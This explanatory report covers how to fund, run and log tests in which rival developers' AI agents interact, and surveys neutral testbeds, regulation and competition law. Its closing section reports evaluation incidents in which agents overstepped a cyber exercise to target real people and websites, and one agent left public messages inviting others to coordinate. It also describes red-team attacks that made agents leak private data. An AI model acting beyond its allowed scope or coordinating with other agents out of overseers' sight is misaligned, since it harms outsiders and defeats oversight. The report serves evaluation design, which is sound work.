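In June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. If both agents had been charged at those prices, each episode would have cost $24.75 for input and $2.50 for output, or $27.25 in total. Running 300 episodes for each of the 55 pairings of ten models, or 16,500 episodes, would have cost $449,625.

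The formula leaves out several costs. Every request also carries the system prompt and descriptions of the agent's tools. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to each request, so 50 replies from a Claude agent would add 330,000 tokens. An agent that checks a catalogue before replying may need two or three requests for one message, and N has to include them all. Private reasoning also costs money. Google, for example, bills it as output.

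### What caching, shorter episodes and cheaper models save

Prices have changed since June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 for input and $40 for output, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google, by contrast, doubled the price of Gemini 4 Argon to $4 and $20 on 1 December, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), so a tournament that began in November would have become more expensive partway through.

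Caching saves more than any recent price cut. The provider stores its processed version of the conversation and charges much less to read it again. At each turn, an agent's only new input is its own last reply and the other side's answer, so about 2.38 million of the 2.475 million input tokens come from the cache and 98,500 are new.

When Fable 5.2 negotiates with GPT-6.2 Astra, cached input tokens cost $0.20 per million on Anthropic's side and $0.40 on OpenAI's. New input tokens cost about $10 per million, because both companies charge 25% extra to cache them. An episode costs $3.70 in total: $0.71 for cached input, $0.99 for new input and $2.00 for output. The table applies each plan's price to all 16,500 episodes, although ten real models would each have a different price.

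| Plan | One episode | 16,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| June prices, no caching | $27.25 | $450,000 |
| December prices, no caching | $21.80 | $360,000 |
| December prices with caching | $3.70 | $61,000 |
| The same, with 50 messages instead of 100 | $1.65 | $27,000 |
| 100 messages with caching, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.10 | $18,000 |

Caching does not reduce the cost of reasoning. If each agent wrote 2,000 tokens of private reasoning before every message, the extra output would raise the cost of the episode by $8, from $3.70 to $11.70. A tester can often reduce the reasoning, but that changes the agent under test.

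The savings also depend on both agents replying promptly. Anthropic's cheapest cache lasts five minutes, and OpenAI's lasts 30 minutes. If the rival takes six minutes to reply near the end of an episode, the Claude agent has to store nearly 50,000 tokens again, which costs about $0.49 instead of $0.01. A one-hour cache avoids this, but storing new tokens in it costs twice the normal input price.

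Shorter episodes are a reasonable way to save tokens in a test of simple price negotiation. They are riskier in a test of conflict, because Anthropic's coding agents took up to four hours to turn on each other. Cheaper models are also risky, because a result for Sonnet and Sol may not hold for Fable and Astra. A tester could still use cheaper models to check the scaffold and find bad prompts before paying for the real runs. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, one-eightieth of the current Astra price.

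Discounts for slow processing are less useful here because each message depends on the one before it. Anthropic halves the price of requests sent in large batches, and OpenAI takes 30% off if it has two hours to answer. If every reply took two hours, a 100-message episode would last more than eight days.

### How long the programme takes

The 16,500 episodes contain about 40.8 billion input tokens. If ten models are used equally, each reads about 4.1 billion. If Fable 5.2 has the same limits as earlier Fable models, reading its share without caching would take 136 hours on Anthropic's lowest standard tier and 17 hours on the highest. Astra would need 68 hours on OpenAI's lowest paid tier and 1.7 hours on the highest.

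The agents take turns, so the slower provider limits the speed of the test. When Fable on Anthropic's highest tier negotiates with Astra on OpenAI's highest tier, OpenAI could process ten times as many tokens as Anthropic. Paying OpenAI for more capacity would not shorten the test, because Astra must still wait for Fable's replies.

For a tester with entry-level accounts, Anthropic would be the slower provider without caching, but OpenAI would be slower with it. Anthropic does not count tokens read from the cache towards the input limit. On its lowest tier, Fable's new input would take only about five and a half hours, so the output limit would become the bottleneck at 14 hours. OpenAI estimates a request's tokens from its length, so cached history apparently still counts and Astra still needs 68 hours.

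These times assume that many episodes run at once. If each reply took 20 seconds, one episode would last 33 minutes, and running all 16,500 in sequence would take more than a year. The times also assume that the tester starts at full speed, but OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, Astra's 1.7 hours would become about 3.5.

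For a small tester, the monthly spending cap is a much tighter limit than the token limits. Fable's share of the programme costs about $5,700 with caching. The token limits would allow it to finish in 14 hours, but the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's Start tier would stretch it to nearly a year. When an account reaches the cap, Anthropic pauses it until the first of the next month. By then the rival's developer may have updated its model.

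### When a delay looks like a decision

Rate limits are most likely to cause trouble late in an episode, when the history is longest. Suppose 40 negotiations on OpenAI's lowest paid tier all reach the last message, in which agents accept an offer or walk away, at the same time. Each request contains nearly 50,000 tokens, so the account can send about 20 a minute and some agents must wait about two minutes.

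If a rate limit delays the seller's reply, the effect depends on the scaffold. One with a 60-second deadline might stop waiting, and the buyer could end the talks. Another might skip the seller's turn, so the buyer makes two offers in a row and appears to concede without being asked.

Retries cause different errors. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit, so a scaffold that keeps retrying can prolong the delay. OpenAI also warns against automatically repeating a request once the program has used part of the reply. If a buying agent has already sent an order for 500 valves when the connection breaks, a second attempt could order 500 more. The duplicate order would then look like the agent's recklessness in the log, even though the software caused it.

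Even short delays can distort a test in which agents compete on speed. In the *Magentic Marketplace* experiments, customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A throttled seller in that market could lose most of its customers even if it had the better offer. If the tester's OpenAI account has much higher rate limits than its Anthropic account, the delays will mostly affect Claude, and running more episodes will only make the false difference look more certain.

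### How to log and exclude affected episodes

For every request, the tester should record when it was sent, when the reply began and ended, how many attempts it took, and any error code. Both companies return the remaining allowance with their replies, which shows whether an agent was close to a limit. The error codes distinguish several causes of failure that look identical to the other agent. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists some of these codes.

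| What the log shows | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error 429 with a waiting time | Temporary limit | Wait at least that long, then retry |
| Error 429, "slow_down" | Traffic to OpenAI rose too fast | Run fewer episodes at once |
| Error 503, "server_is_overloaded" | OpenAI lacks capacity | Wait and retry |
| Error 429, "enforced_spend_limit_reached" | Anthropic's monthly cap | Pause the test |
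| "credit_balance_exhausted" | No prepaid OpenAI credit left | Pause the test and add credit |
| No error, but a slow reply | Long reasoning or a busy server | Compare with the number of tokens written |

Before seeing any results, the tester should decide which episodes to exclude, such as those where an agent lost a turn or missed a deadline after an error. The report should give the number of exclusions for each pairing.

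Excluding throttled episodes can itself bias the results, because long episodes hit limits more often and may contain more conflict. Suppose sellers break agreements in 10 of 20 long episodes and 4 of 80 short ones, a true rate of 14%. If throttling spoils half of the long episodes at random and the tester drops them, 9 broken agreements remain in 90 episodes, and the measured rate falls to 10%.

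Pausing a throttled episode is better than discarding it. The scaffold already stores the whole conversation, so it can stop both agents' clocks and continue from the last complete message. If the test involves a codebase, the scaffold must also save the files, and if it involves a market, the orders and stock. Where speed affects the outcome, the tester can hold every reply until a fixed time has passed, say 60 seconds, so that both sides answer at the same pace. This also removes real differences in speed, so a tester who wants to know how speed affects results in practice needs separate runs without the delay.

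Timeouts need particular care with models that reason at length. A short deadline removes the episodes in which an agent reasoned longest, and these may be the hardest ones. Timed-out requests can also cost money, because since November 2026 Google Cloud has charged for Gemini 4 replies longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request times out.

### Who grants higher limits and free credits

The company under test usually decides whether a tester gets more capacity. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. A tester who stays well below the cap to avoid throttling might not qualify. Google offers "no guarantees" that it will raise a limit. OpenAI sells reserved capacity to large customers, which helps only testers who can afford it.

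Anthropic says that academic and research discounts "may be available". Free credits from Anthropic's or OpenAI's researcher programme cover only that company's side of a cross-developer test. In the $3.70 episode, free Claude access would save $1.73 and leave the OpenAI bill unchanged. A researcher with credits from only one company might also run more tests that pair that company's model with itself, because those tests are free.

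Researchers who need their credits renewed may soften a conclusion or choose a safer topic. Disclosing the credits lets readers judge the risk but doesn't remove it.

For a small study, the tester can avoid the problem by paying for the tokens. With caching, 300 episodes between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $1,110, which many research grants could cover. About $520 of that goes to Anthropic, just over the Start tier's monthly cap, so the tester would need a higher tier or a second month. The full programme of 55 pairings needs a larger funder, and money from a foundation or government would make the tester less dependent on the companies. But the developers would still limit how fast the tester could use the tokens.

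## Which neutral testbeds have been proposed or built?

The most advanced plan for a neutral testbed is the Scaling Trust Arena in Britain, where AI agents will run small businesses while other teams try to break them. It should open in early 2027. A separate fund of up to $10 million, announced in June 2026, is open to researchers who want to build more testbeds. Government institutes have already tested agents from many developers, but in their largest public exercise they tested each agent separately. Terrarium, a free research environment, lets agents interact, but its first experiments used only OpenAI's models.

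### The Scaling Trust Arena

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research. Its Scaling Trust programme has £49.8 million to develop ways for agents to deal safely with agents they have no reason to trust. The programme pays for basic research and open-source tools, and will test both against live attacks in a testbed called the Arena. In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), ARIA sought a partner to build the Arena and set aside about £10 million over three years, starting with a one-year contract.

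ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a planned physical site in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run a successful organisation, while others will act as red teams and earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses in their rivals' agents.

ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, the hacker collective BT6 and the engineering firm Amodo Design. Andon Labs is a natural choice because it already runs Vending-Bench Arena, where rival developers' models compete in a simulated market. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and compete in the real economy to make the most profit. Eight of the businesses shown on the benchmark's page had made eleven sales between them, and all eight were losing money. With so few sales, one lucky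 order can change the ranking, so profit may be a poor measure of an agent's skill until the Arena's economy is busy.

In March, ARIA planned to launch a digital arena in October 2026, then add simulations of the physical world, and bring in robots later if they made the tests more realistic. The opening has since slipped by a few months, and the physical site is now part of the launch. ARIA has published an initial specification and is still asking for comments on it, so the rules may still change.

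### Whose agents will enter

The Arena is open to any team in the world, so most entries will probably be agents that teams have built on a model of their choice, rather than products that OpenAI or Anthropic has entered itself. ARIA doesn't exclude developers, but it doesn't mention inviting them in its request for proposals.

With open entry, which models meet depends on what the entrants choose. If 30 of 40 teams built on Claude and the Arena paired teams at random, 56% of the pairings would be between two Claude agents. ARIA has reserved the right to restrict the types of model in a challenge and could use it to require a mixture, but it has not said that it will.

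Teams will host their own agents and connect them through the Arena's programming interface, although ARIA may offer credits for outside hosting. Because each team rents a model under its own contract, the Arena can open without negotiating an agreement with any developer. But the organisers will see only the agents' messages, not the models that produced them.

ARIA also plans to enter a baseline agent and a baseline red team. If it kept them unchanged from quarter to quarter, results against them could show whether the other entrants had improved. The programme is paying for template agents that teams can adapt. If teams kept the template's scaffold and changed only the model, the models would be easier to compare, but the Arena would be less varied than a real market.

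### How a challenge works

ARIA distinguishes benchmarks from challenges. A benchmark scores one agent, or part of one, on a particular skill. It involves no live interaction, so anyone can download and run it. A challenge brings several agents together, so it is a cross-developer test whenever their models come from different companies.

At the start of a challenge, every agent receives a task and a security policy. In the valve example, the selling agent's task might be to sell 500 valves at a profit, and its policy might forbid it from revealing what the valves cost to make. The agents interact and report what they have done, and the Arena gives each agent separate scores for utility (how well it completed the task) and security (how well it kept to its policy).

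ARIA wants two scores because an agent that refuses to talk to anyone will never leak a secret but is useless. Suppose one selling agent closes 90 deals out of 100 and reveals its costs in 20 of them, while another closes 60 and reveals its costs once. To combine these results into a single average, ARIA would have to decide how many lost deals one leak is worth. With separate scores, the company that will use the agent can decide. ARIA accepts that an insecure agent becomes less useful over time because leaks harm its owner, but that harm may come long after the challenge ends. ARIA also plans to record what each agent spends on a task and how well it does across different challenges.

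Red teams score only by making another agent break its policy, not by completing tasks. Their attacks should find weaknesses faster than ordinary trading would, but the resulting failure rate is a poor estimate of how often two honest agents harm each other. The Arena could measure both rates if it reports encounters with red teams separately from the rest.

ARIA lists some possible challenges in its programme thesis, which sets out the case for the work. In one, agents must reach a deal within a strict limit on time or tokens. In another, two agents earn points for finding which items appear in both of their private lists, and lose points if either learns anything else about the other's list. Two companies that wanted to identify their shared customers would face the same problem. Cryptographers know how to solve it, and the challenge would show whether agents think of using their methods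 without being told.

The more open-ended ideas have no known best strategy. In one, a laboratory run by agents might have to teach a new method to a competitor it doesn't trust. In another, teams of robots might map a disaster site while some of them share false information. ARIA describes all of these as examples, not commitments.

### Prizes, publication and control

ARIA tentatively plans to award £250,000 each quarter, split among the active challenges, and a £1 million grand prize each season. This money should attract skilled teams and keep them coming back, but entrants will also tune their agents to win. The Arena's results will therefore show what agents can do when their owners work hard on them, which may be quite different from how an ordinary supplier's agent behaves.

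ARIA wants anyone to be able to use the results, including transcripts, under a permissive licence. In its thesis, ARIA suggests releasing material after 60 days by default, with embargoes for security flaws, and says it will ask teams to open-source their work after they have competed, including model weights where relevant. A team that rents GPT or Claude has no weights to release, but it could publish its system prompt and scaffold. Other testers could then read the instructions each agent was given, which companies normally keep secret. The transcripts would also contain thousands of replies from rival developers' models, so publishing them would raise the contract problem described earlier.

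ARIA argues that the Arena can provide "neutral testing grounds" that no single AI lab or for-profit organisation could run. That claim is too strong, since Andon Labs, a company, has already run three developers' models in one market. But ARIA does have advantages, because it sells no model of its own, can fund the work for years, and will choose the challenges itself while its contractors build and operate them.

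ARIA also proposes an oversight board, with members from universities, industry and civil society, to rule on changes to the challenges. The thesis does not specify who would have to sit on the board for foreign teams to trust its decisions, which matters if Chinese and American developers' agents are to compete for the same prize in a British public project.

The Arena itself will be a target. In the request for proposals, ARIA asks the builders to plan for agents that break out of their sandbox (the sealed environment they run in), teams entering under many false names, theft of other entrants' code, and attempts to overload the system. ARIA is willing to explore a safe harbour that would protect the builders from some of the legal risks, but has not promised one. Even with that protection for the operator, a red team that jailbroke a rival's model could still be in breach of that developer's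 API terms.

### The $10 million funding call

The other large source of money is a joint call for research proposals. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call on 11 June. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The funders offered up to $10 million in total, with proposals due by 8 August and winners expected to be announced in autumn 2026. The grants are for academic and independent researchers, so Google would help pay for a testbed without running it.

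Testbeds are one of four subjects. The others are the science of how groups of agents behave, the protocols that agents use to identify and trust each other, and methods of monitoring and controlling them. The funders put particular stress on testbeds because work on the other three is hard to compare without one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* sets out five requirements:

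- Scalable: the testbed can hold a realistic number of agents, with varied tools and knowledge.
- High-fidelity: the agents behave like the leading agents of the day, not like simplified versions of them.
- Externally valid: researchers can explain in which real conditions the results should hold, and in which they shouldn't.
- Safe and secure: researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it out.
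- Reproducible: other researchers can use the testbed to compare different methods.

These requirements are sensible, but fidelity limits scale because a thousand leading agents with long memories are expensive to run. The funders suggest distilling a leading model into a smaller, cheaper one. Distilling Claude or GPT comes close to what the no-compete clauses are meant to prevent, so a researcher would probably need the developer's permission or have to imitate an open model instead.

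Fidelity also conflicts with reproducibility, because most leading models are closed and change over time, unlike downloaded ones. A testbed could run every experiment with both closed and open models. The closed-model results would describe current agents, and the open-model results would let other researchers check the method years later.

External validity may be the hardest requirement to meet. If agents in a simulated market break 5% of their agreements, researchers need records of real negotiations between agents to know whether that figure applies to real purchasing. Those records belong to companies that have little reason to share them. The funders invite proposals on how to use data from real deployments, and such work would be valuable even from a team that didn't build a testbed.

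None of the five requirements is that the agents come from different developers. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the call as being about "multi-principal" deployments, in which agents act for different owners. A valve manufacturer and its supplier are different owners even if both use Claude. A testbed that ran only Claude could therefore meet all five requirements without showing how Claude behaves toward GPT.

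The funders could add a sixth requirement, that every testbed report results for each pair of developers, including each developer paired with itself as a baseline. At December 2026 prices, the 55 pairings priced earlier need about $61,000 of tokens with caching, so 1% of the fund would cover them. The funders also welcome software that connects testbeds to each other or records what happens across many agents. A shared format for those records would help cross-developer tests in particular, because developers' own logs differ.

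### What government institutes have tested

The UK AI Security Institute has brought rival developers into one public exercise. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, members of the public attacked AI agents on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. The institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the prizes, and experts from the institute and its American counterpart acted as judges, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*.

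The attackers tried to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. The models were anonymous, so nobody could target a particular developer. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. This rate depends as much on the attackers as on the models, because people reuse tricks that work and abandon models that are hard to attack.

In the challenge, people attacked one agent at a time, and the agents did not interact with each other. Its organisation is still a useful example, because three rival developers helped pay for a contest that would expose weaknesses in leading models, and they accepted government judges. An institute could keep those arrangements and replace the human attackers with other developers' agents.

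In 2025, institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and Britain, carried out a joint exercise on agents through their international network. They tested, in several languages, whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or posed cybersecurity risks. "Joint" here refers to the close cooperation between the testers, as the agents did not interact with each other.

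The Australian AI Safety Institute has gone further in describing the problem, but not in testing it. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) summarises research that Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit, did for the Safety Institute. The research distinguishes three settings. Inside one organisation, the owner can set rules for all the agents and monitor them. When agents from separate organisations interact, nobody governs all of them, but the organisations can agree on safeguards, monitoring and points where a person steps in. On the open web, an agent may meet unfamiliar agents with no common rules and no way to check their identity.

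The advice changes with the setting. A company should test its own agents together as a system, agree on rules with its partners before their agents interact, and assume that an unknown agent might be hostile or incompatible. ARIA's Arena will resemble the open web most closely, because anyone may enter and some entrants will be there to attack. As partners, the valve manufacturer and its supplier could add a shared test to the rules they agree on, such as 300 trial negotiations with imaginary stock before the first real order. The test would be small and private, but it would use both companies' finished agents.

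Standards could make all of these tests easier to assemble. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched an AI agent standards initiative covering security and the ability of different companies' agents to work together. If agents had a common way to prove who they are and what they are allowed to do, testbed operators could add a new agent without writing special software for it, though the standard would not show how the agent behaves.

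### A testbed run by a consortium

Developers could also create a testbed through a shared organization such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members already include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. One membership agreement could replace a separate deal between each pair of companies. Members could also supply their real products, which outsiders find hard to obtain.

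A testbed is neutral if none of the tested developers controls it. An industry association, however, answers to its members, who might agree to drop a test that embarrassed all of them, such as one in which every leading model joined a price-fixing cartel. A consortium with a wider membership would have less reason to drop it. MLCommons, whose members include universities as well as companies, publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that scores how AI systems respond to hazardous requests. AILuminate tests each system on its own, so MLCommons would need new methods to test interactions between systems, but it has experience getting competitors to accept a common score.

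### Terrarium and other open environments

Researchers who can't wait for an institution can use free software. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a testbed for groups of agents that each hold private information. The agents communicate through "blackboards", shared logs that they can add messages to but not delete from. The researcher can read every blackboard and decides which agents can read each one.

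In the main task, ten agents arrange meetings. Each knows only its own owner's preferred times. The timetable earns points for meetings that everyone can get to and for times that people like. Terrarium then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (points − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

If the worst timetable would earn 2 points, the best would earn 12 and the agents' own timetable earns 10, their score is 100 × (10 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 80. A common scale like this suits a cross-developer test. If groups of agents from developer A scored 80, groups from developer B scored 82 and mixed groups scored 60, the tester would know that mixing them had lowered the score by about 20 points.

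Nakamura and colleagues did not run that comparison. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and every group scored between 73 and 83 on the meetings task. In another task, where agents schedule household appliances to save energy, the smallest model had the highest average, 77 compared with 66 for the largest. But the smallest model's results varied greatly from run to run. It also often failed to finish, and the researchers left unfinished runs out of the averages, which may have raised its average.

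The researchers then attacked the meetings task. An agent told to keep other people's information private revealed it when a second agent asked. Flooding an agent with text until it exceeded its memory limit caused an error in all 30 runs. Three rounds of false messages lowered the score only from 81.8 to 79.1, and a hostile agent inside the group lowered it by 0.1, far less than the variation between runs. These figures don't support the paper's claim that one hostile agent is enough to misalign the whole system.

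Terrarium can probably run several developers' models together, because researchers can swap the model behind each agent. The first version covers only tasks in which the agents share a goal, and the researchers left competition and negotiation to future work. It could therefore test whether Claude and GPT misunderstand each other while arranging a meeting, but not whether one cheats the other in a sale. *Magentic Marketplace*, the simulated market described earlier, is a better starting point for testing sales.

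ARIA's request for proposals names two more projects as references, the Concordia Contest and Game Arena. The Concordia Contest tests how well agents cooperate with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Game Arena's methods would suit a neutral testbed, but Game Arena itself isn't neutral, because Google DeepMind and Google-owned Kaggle run it and Google's own models compete in it.

The table shows how far each project had got by December 2026.

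| Project | Who runs it | Which agents take part | Do agents interact? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling Trust Arena | ARIA, with three contractors | Any team's, plus red teams | Yes | Funded, opening in early 2027 |
| ARIA's robot challenges | ARIA | Teams of robots | Yes | Proposed |
| Testbeds from the joint call | Researchers who win grants | Not fixed | Yes | Money offered, awards expected in autumn 2026 |
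| UK red-teaming challenge | Gray Swan, with government judges | 22 anonymous models | No, people attack them | Finished in 2025 |
| Terrarium | Any researcher who downloads it | OpenAI's at first, others possible | Yes, on shared goals | Available |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Andon Labs | Models from two or three developers per round | Yes | Running |

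## What would a neutral testbed still fail to solve?

If the developers cooperated, a neutral operator could avoid most of the problems caused by contracts, changing models and hidden instructions. It would still have far too many pairings to test, and somebody would have to pay for the tests. A testbed also creates new problems, because developers can refuse to take part, agents can harm people outside the test, and both agents and developers may behave differently because they know about it.

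### What an operator changes about the five obstacles

Contract terms are the easiest obstacle to deal with, because each developer can waive them in a single agreement with the operator. Testing a finished agent also requires permission from the company that built it, such as the valve supplier. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have already accepted part of such an agreement. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, they promise not to train their models on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. In a cross-developer test, one agent's output is the other's input, so if both developers have signed, the promise should cover the whole transcript.

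The operator could also ask for a frozen version that keeps the same weights, serving software and classifiers throughout the test. The EU code lists on-premise access as a way to give evaluators a model, and this could let the operator check that nothing had changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can already switch off developers' cybersecurity classifiers for its tests, and a similar arrangement would stop fallbacks from hiding hostile behaviour. But customers soon switch to newer versions. If a developer replaces its model every two months, a three-month test will produce results for an agent that is no longer on the market.

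Companies could give the testbed's operator their system prompts in confidence, though most of these prompts would have to come from the businesses that deploy the agents. Readers would then have to trust the results, because nobody outside could repeat the test with the same prompts. The operator would also be an attractive target for thieves, because it would hold several rivals' most valuable instructions.

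A shared testbed avoids some duplicate testing. If five developers each test their own agent against the other four, they run 20 sets of tests to cover ten pairs, whereas a testbed operator needs to run only ten. The count still grows with every prompt, scaffold and release, so the operator has to choose a small sample by the methods described earlier.

A neutral testbed would shift the cost to whoever funds its operator, and realistic tests can cost far more than bare conversations. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a Claude agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had approved the app. At that price, 300 runs for each of 55 pairings would cost $16.5 million, compared with about $61,000 for the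 negotiations priced earlier. The researchers think changes to the scaffold could cut the cost tenfold, which would still leave $1.65 million. Signatories of the EU code promise outside evaluators "adequate free access", but the code does not define how many episodes that covers.

### Access depends on the developers' consent

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. AISI lost early access in September 2026 because of the White House request described earlier, which was meant to make sure that US systems were secure first (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration had reversed its position by 11 October. AISI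 regained access after 17 days, so a ten-day tournament could have begun and ended while it had none.

The US government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help the industry develop standards but does not seek to impose requirements either.

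An operator could depend less on any one government by working through several. An international network of evaluation institutes has ten members, including Britain, the US, Japan and the EU, and completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If several members ran the same testbed, one could continue when another lost access, as long as developers still supplied their models to at least one of them.

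State laws in the US do little to change this. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model. A developer can comply by describing tests that involve only its own model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving "a frontier model". If a selling agent cheated a thousand buyers out of $500 each, the total loss of $500,000 would be far below that threshold.

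Under SB 53, lending a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can put an unreleased agent into a testbed without first publishing the report that a release requires.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties fall on each developer separately, so they would probably lead to a cross-developer test only if a developer had promised one in its own framework.

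The EU code comes closer. Its list of possible sources of serious risk includes a model's tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems, and interactions between systems in general. Signatories must consider these sources when they identify risks, and their tests must match the conditions in which they expect customers to use the model. A developer that expects its agents to meet rivals' agents therefore has good reason to test them together. But the code's examples of suitable methods, which include benchmarks, simulations and attacks by testers, do not mention rival models, so a developer could study collusion between copies of its own model and argue that it had done enough.

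The code also requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with exemptions. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. A developer might plausibly claim this exemption for cross-developer tests, because few people have run them.

The AI Act may eventually compel developers to give access to their models. The Commission's powers to request access were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In principle, the Commission could request access to two developers' models and run them together. That would be a new use of the power, and a developer might object that the Commission may examine its model but not expose it to a competitor's.

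### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law limits what information rivals can exchange. The riskiest subjects are future prices, launch dates, capacity and product plans, because companies that know these things about each other can stop competing without explicitly agreeing to. A testbed gives developers reasons to discuss some of these subjects. For example, to schedule a test of an unreleased agent, a developer has to reveal when the agent will be ready.

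Deciding jointly what to do with the results could be even riskier legally. If five developers agreed to delay any agent that failed a test, they would be limiting what customers can buy, and a safety motive might not be enough of a defence. Each developer should therefore decide on its own whether to release. Sharing failure rates for agents already on sale is much less risky, since anyone with an API account could measure them.

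A third party can collect sensitive information from each developer and publish only aggregates. US antitrust agencies used to give surveys of health care prices and costs a safe harbour if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees protection, but they illustrate how much aggregation is needed to hide one company's data.

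A result for one pairing combines data from only two developers, so it would fail that test. Averaging over all five developers would protect them, but it would hide which agents clash, which is what the testbed is meant to find out. A reasonable compromise is to publish results by pairing for released agents and only pooled results for unreleased ones. The operator must also avoid passing one developer's plans to another, because authorities can treat a go-between as part of an illegal exchange.

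The EU code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and lets them use forecasts produced with other providers. But under the code, cooperation must comply with other EU law, so signing it does not protect anyone from a competition case.

### Keeping the agents inside the test

In summer 2026 AISI and two developers disclosed that models had acted against outsiders during safety evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of them, an agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases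 only the vigilance of people outside the test prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both steps were common practice and were meant to help measure what the models could do. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to finish within the rules. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI had no system designed to monitor the runs live and noticed only on 28 July. It then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

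OpenAI disclosed a separate case from tests by Irregular, an outside evaluator. OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and hacked a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional company. Anthropic had disclosed a very similar case a week earlier. A source told Axios, in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run. The explanation is plausible, but one unnamed source is weak evidence. It concerns these cases and not AISI's, where the internet access was intentional.

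A site that hosts several developers' agents has more parties who can misunderstand each other. Five developers and an operator, for example, form 15 pairs. All six should sign one protocol that specifies what the agents can reach, which safeguards are off, who watches the runs, who can stop them, and who warns outsiders if something goes wrong, as AISI had to warn GitHub and some of its users.

In AISI's incident, one agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise. Later agents found and used what it had left behind, so runs that AISI had started separately were no longer independent. In a cross-developer test, material left by developer A's agent could change how B's agent behaves days later. The tester might blame B, and the earlier calculations of how many episodes a pairing needs would no longer hold, because they assume independent episodes. The operator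 has to reset every shared file, account and message board between episodes, but it can't reset the public internet.

AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This matters in a large tournament because even rare harmful actions become likely over many episodes. If one episode in 10,000 led to an action against an outsider, a programme of 16,500 episodes would have an 81% chance of producing at least one such action.

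AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A closed network with imaginary customers is enough for most tests of bargaining, but ARIA's Arena will be harder to contain because its agents are meant to sell real products to real people.

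### Who pays, who publishes and who takes the blame

An operator that relies on money from the companies it tests may avoid tests that would embarrass them. Developers could pay fixed contributions several years in advance, with no refund if they disliked the results. Public money, as in ARIA's case, removes this financial dependence more completely. But a developer that pays nothing can still withhold its next model, so even a publicly funded operator has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

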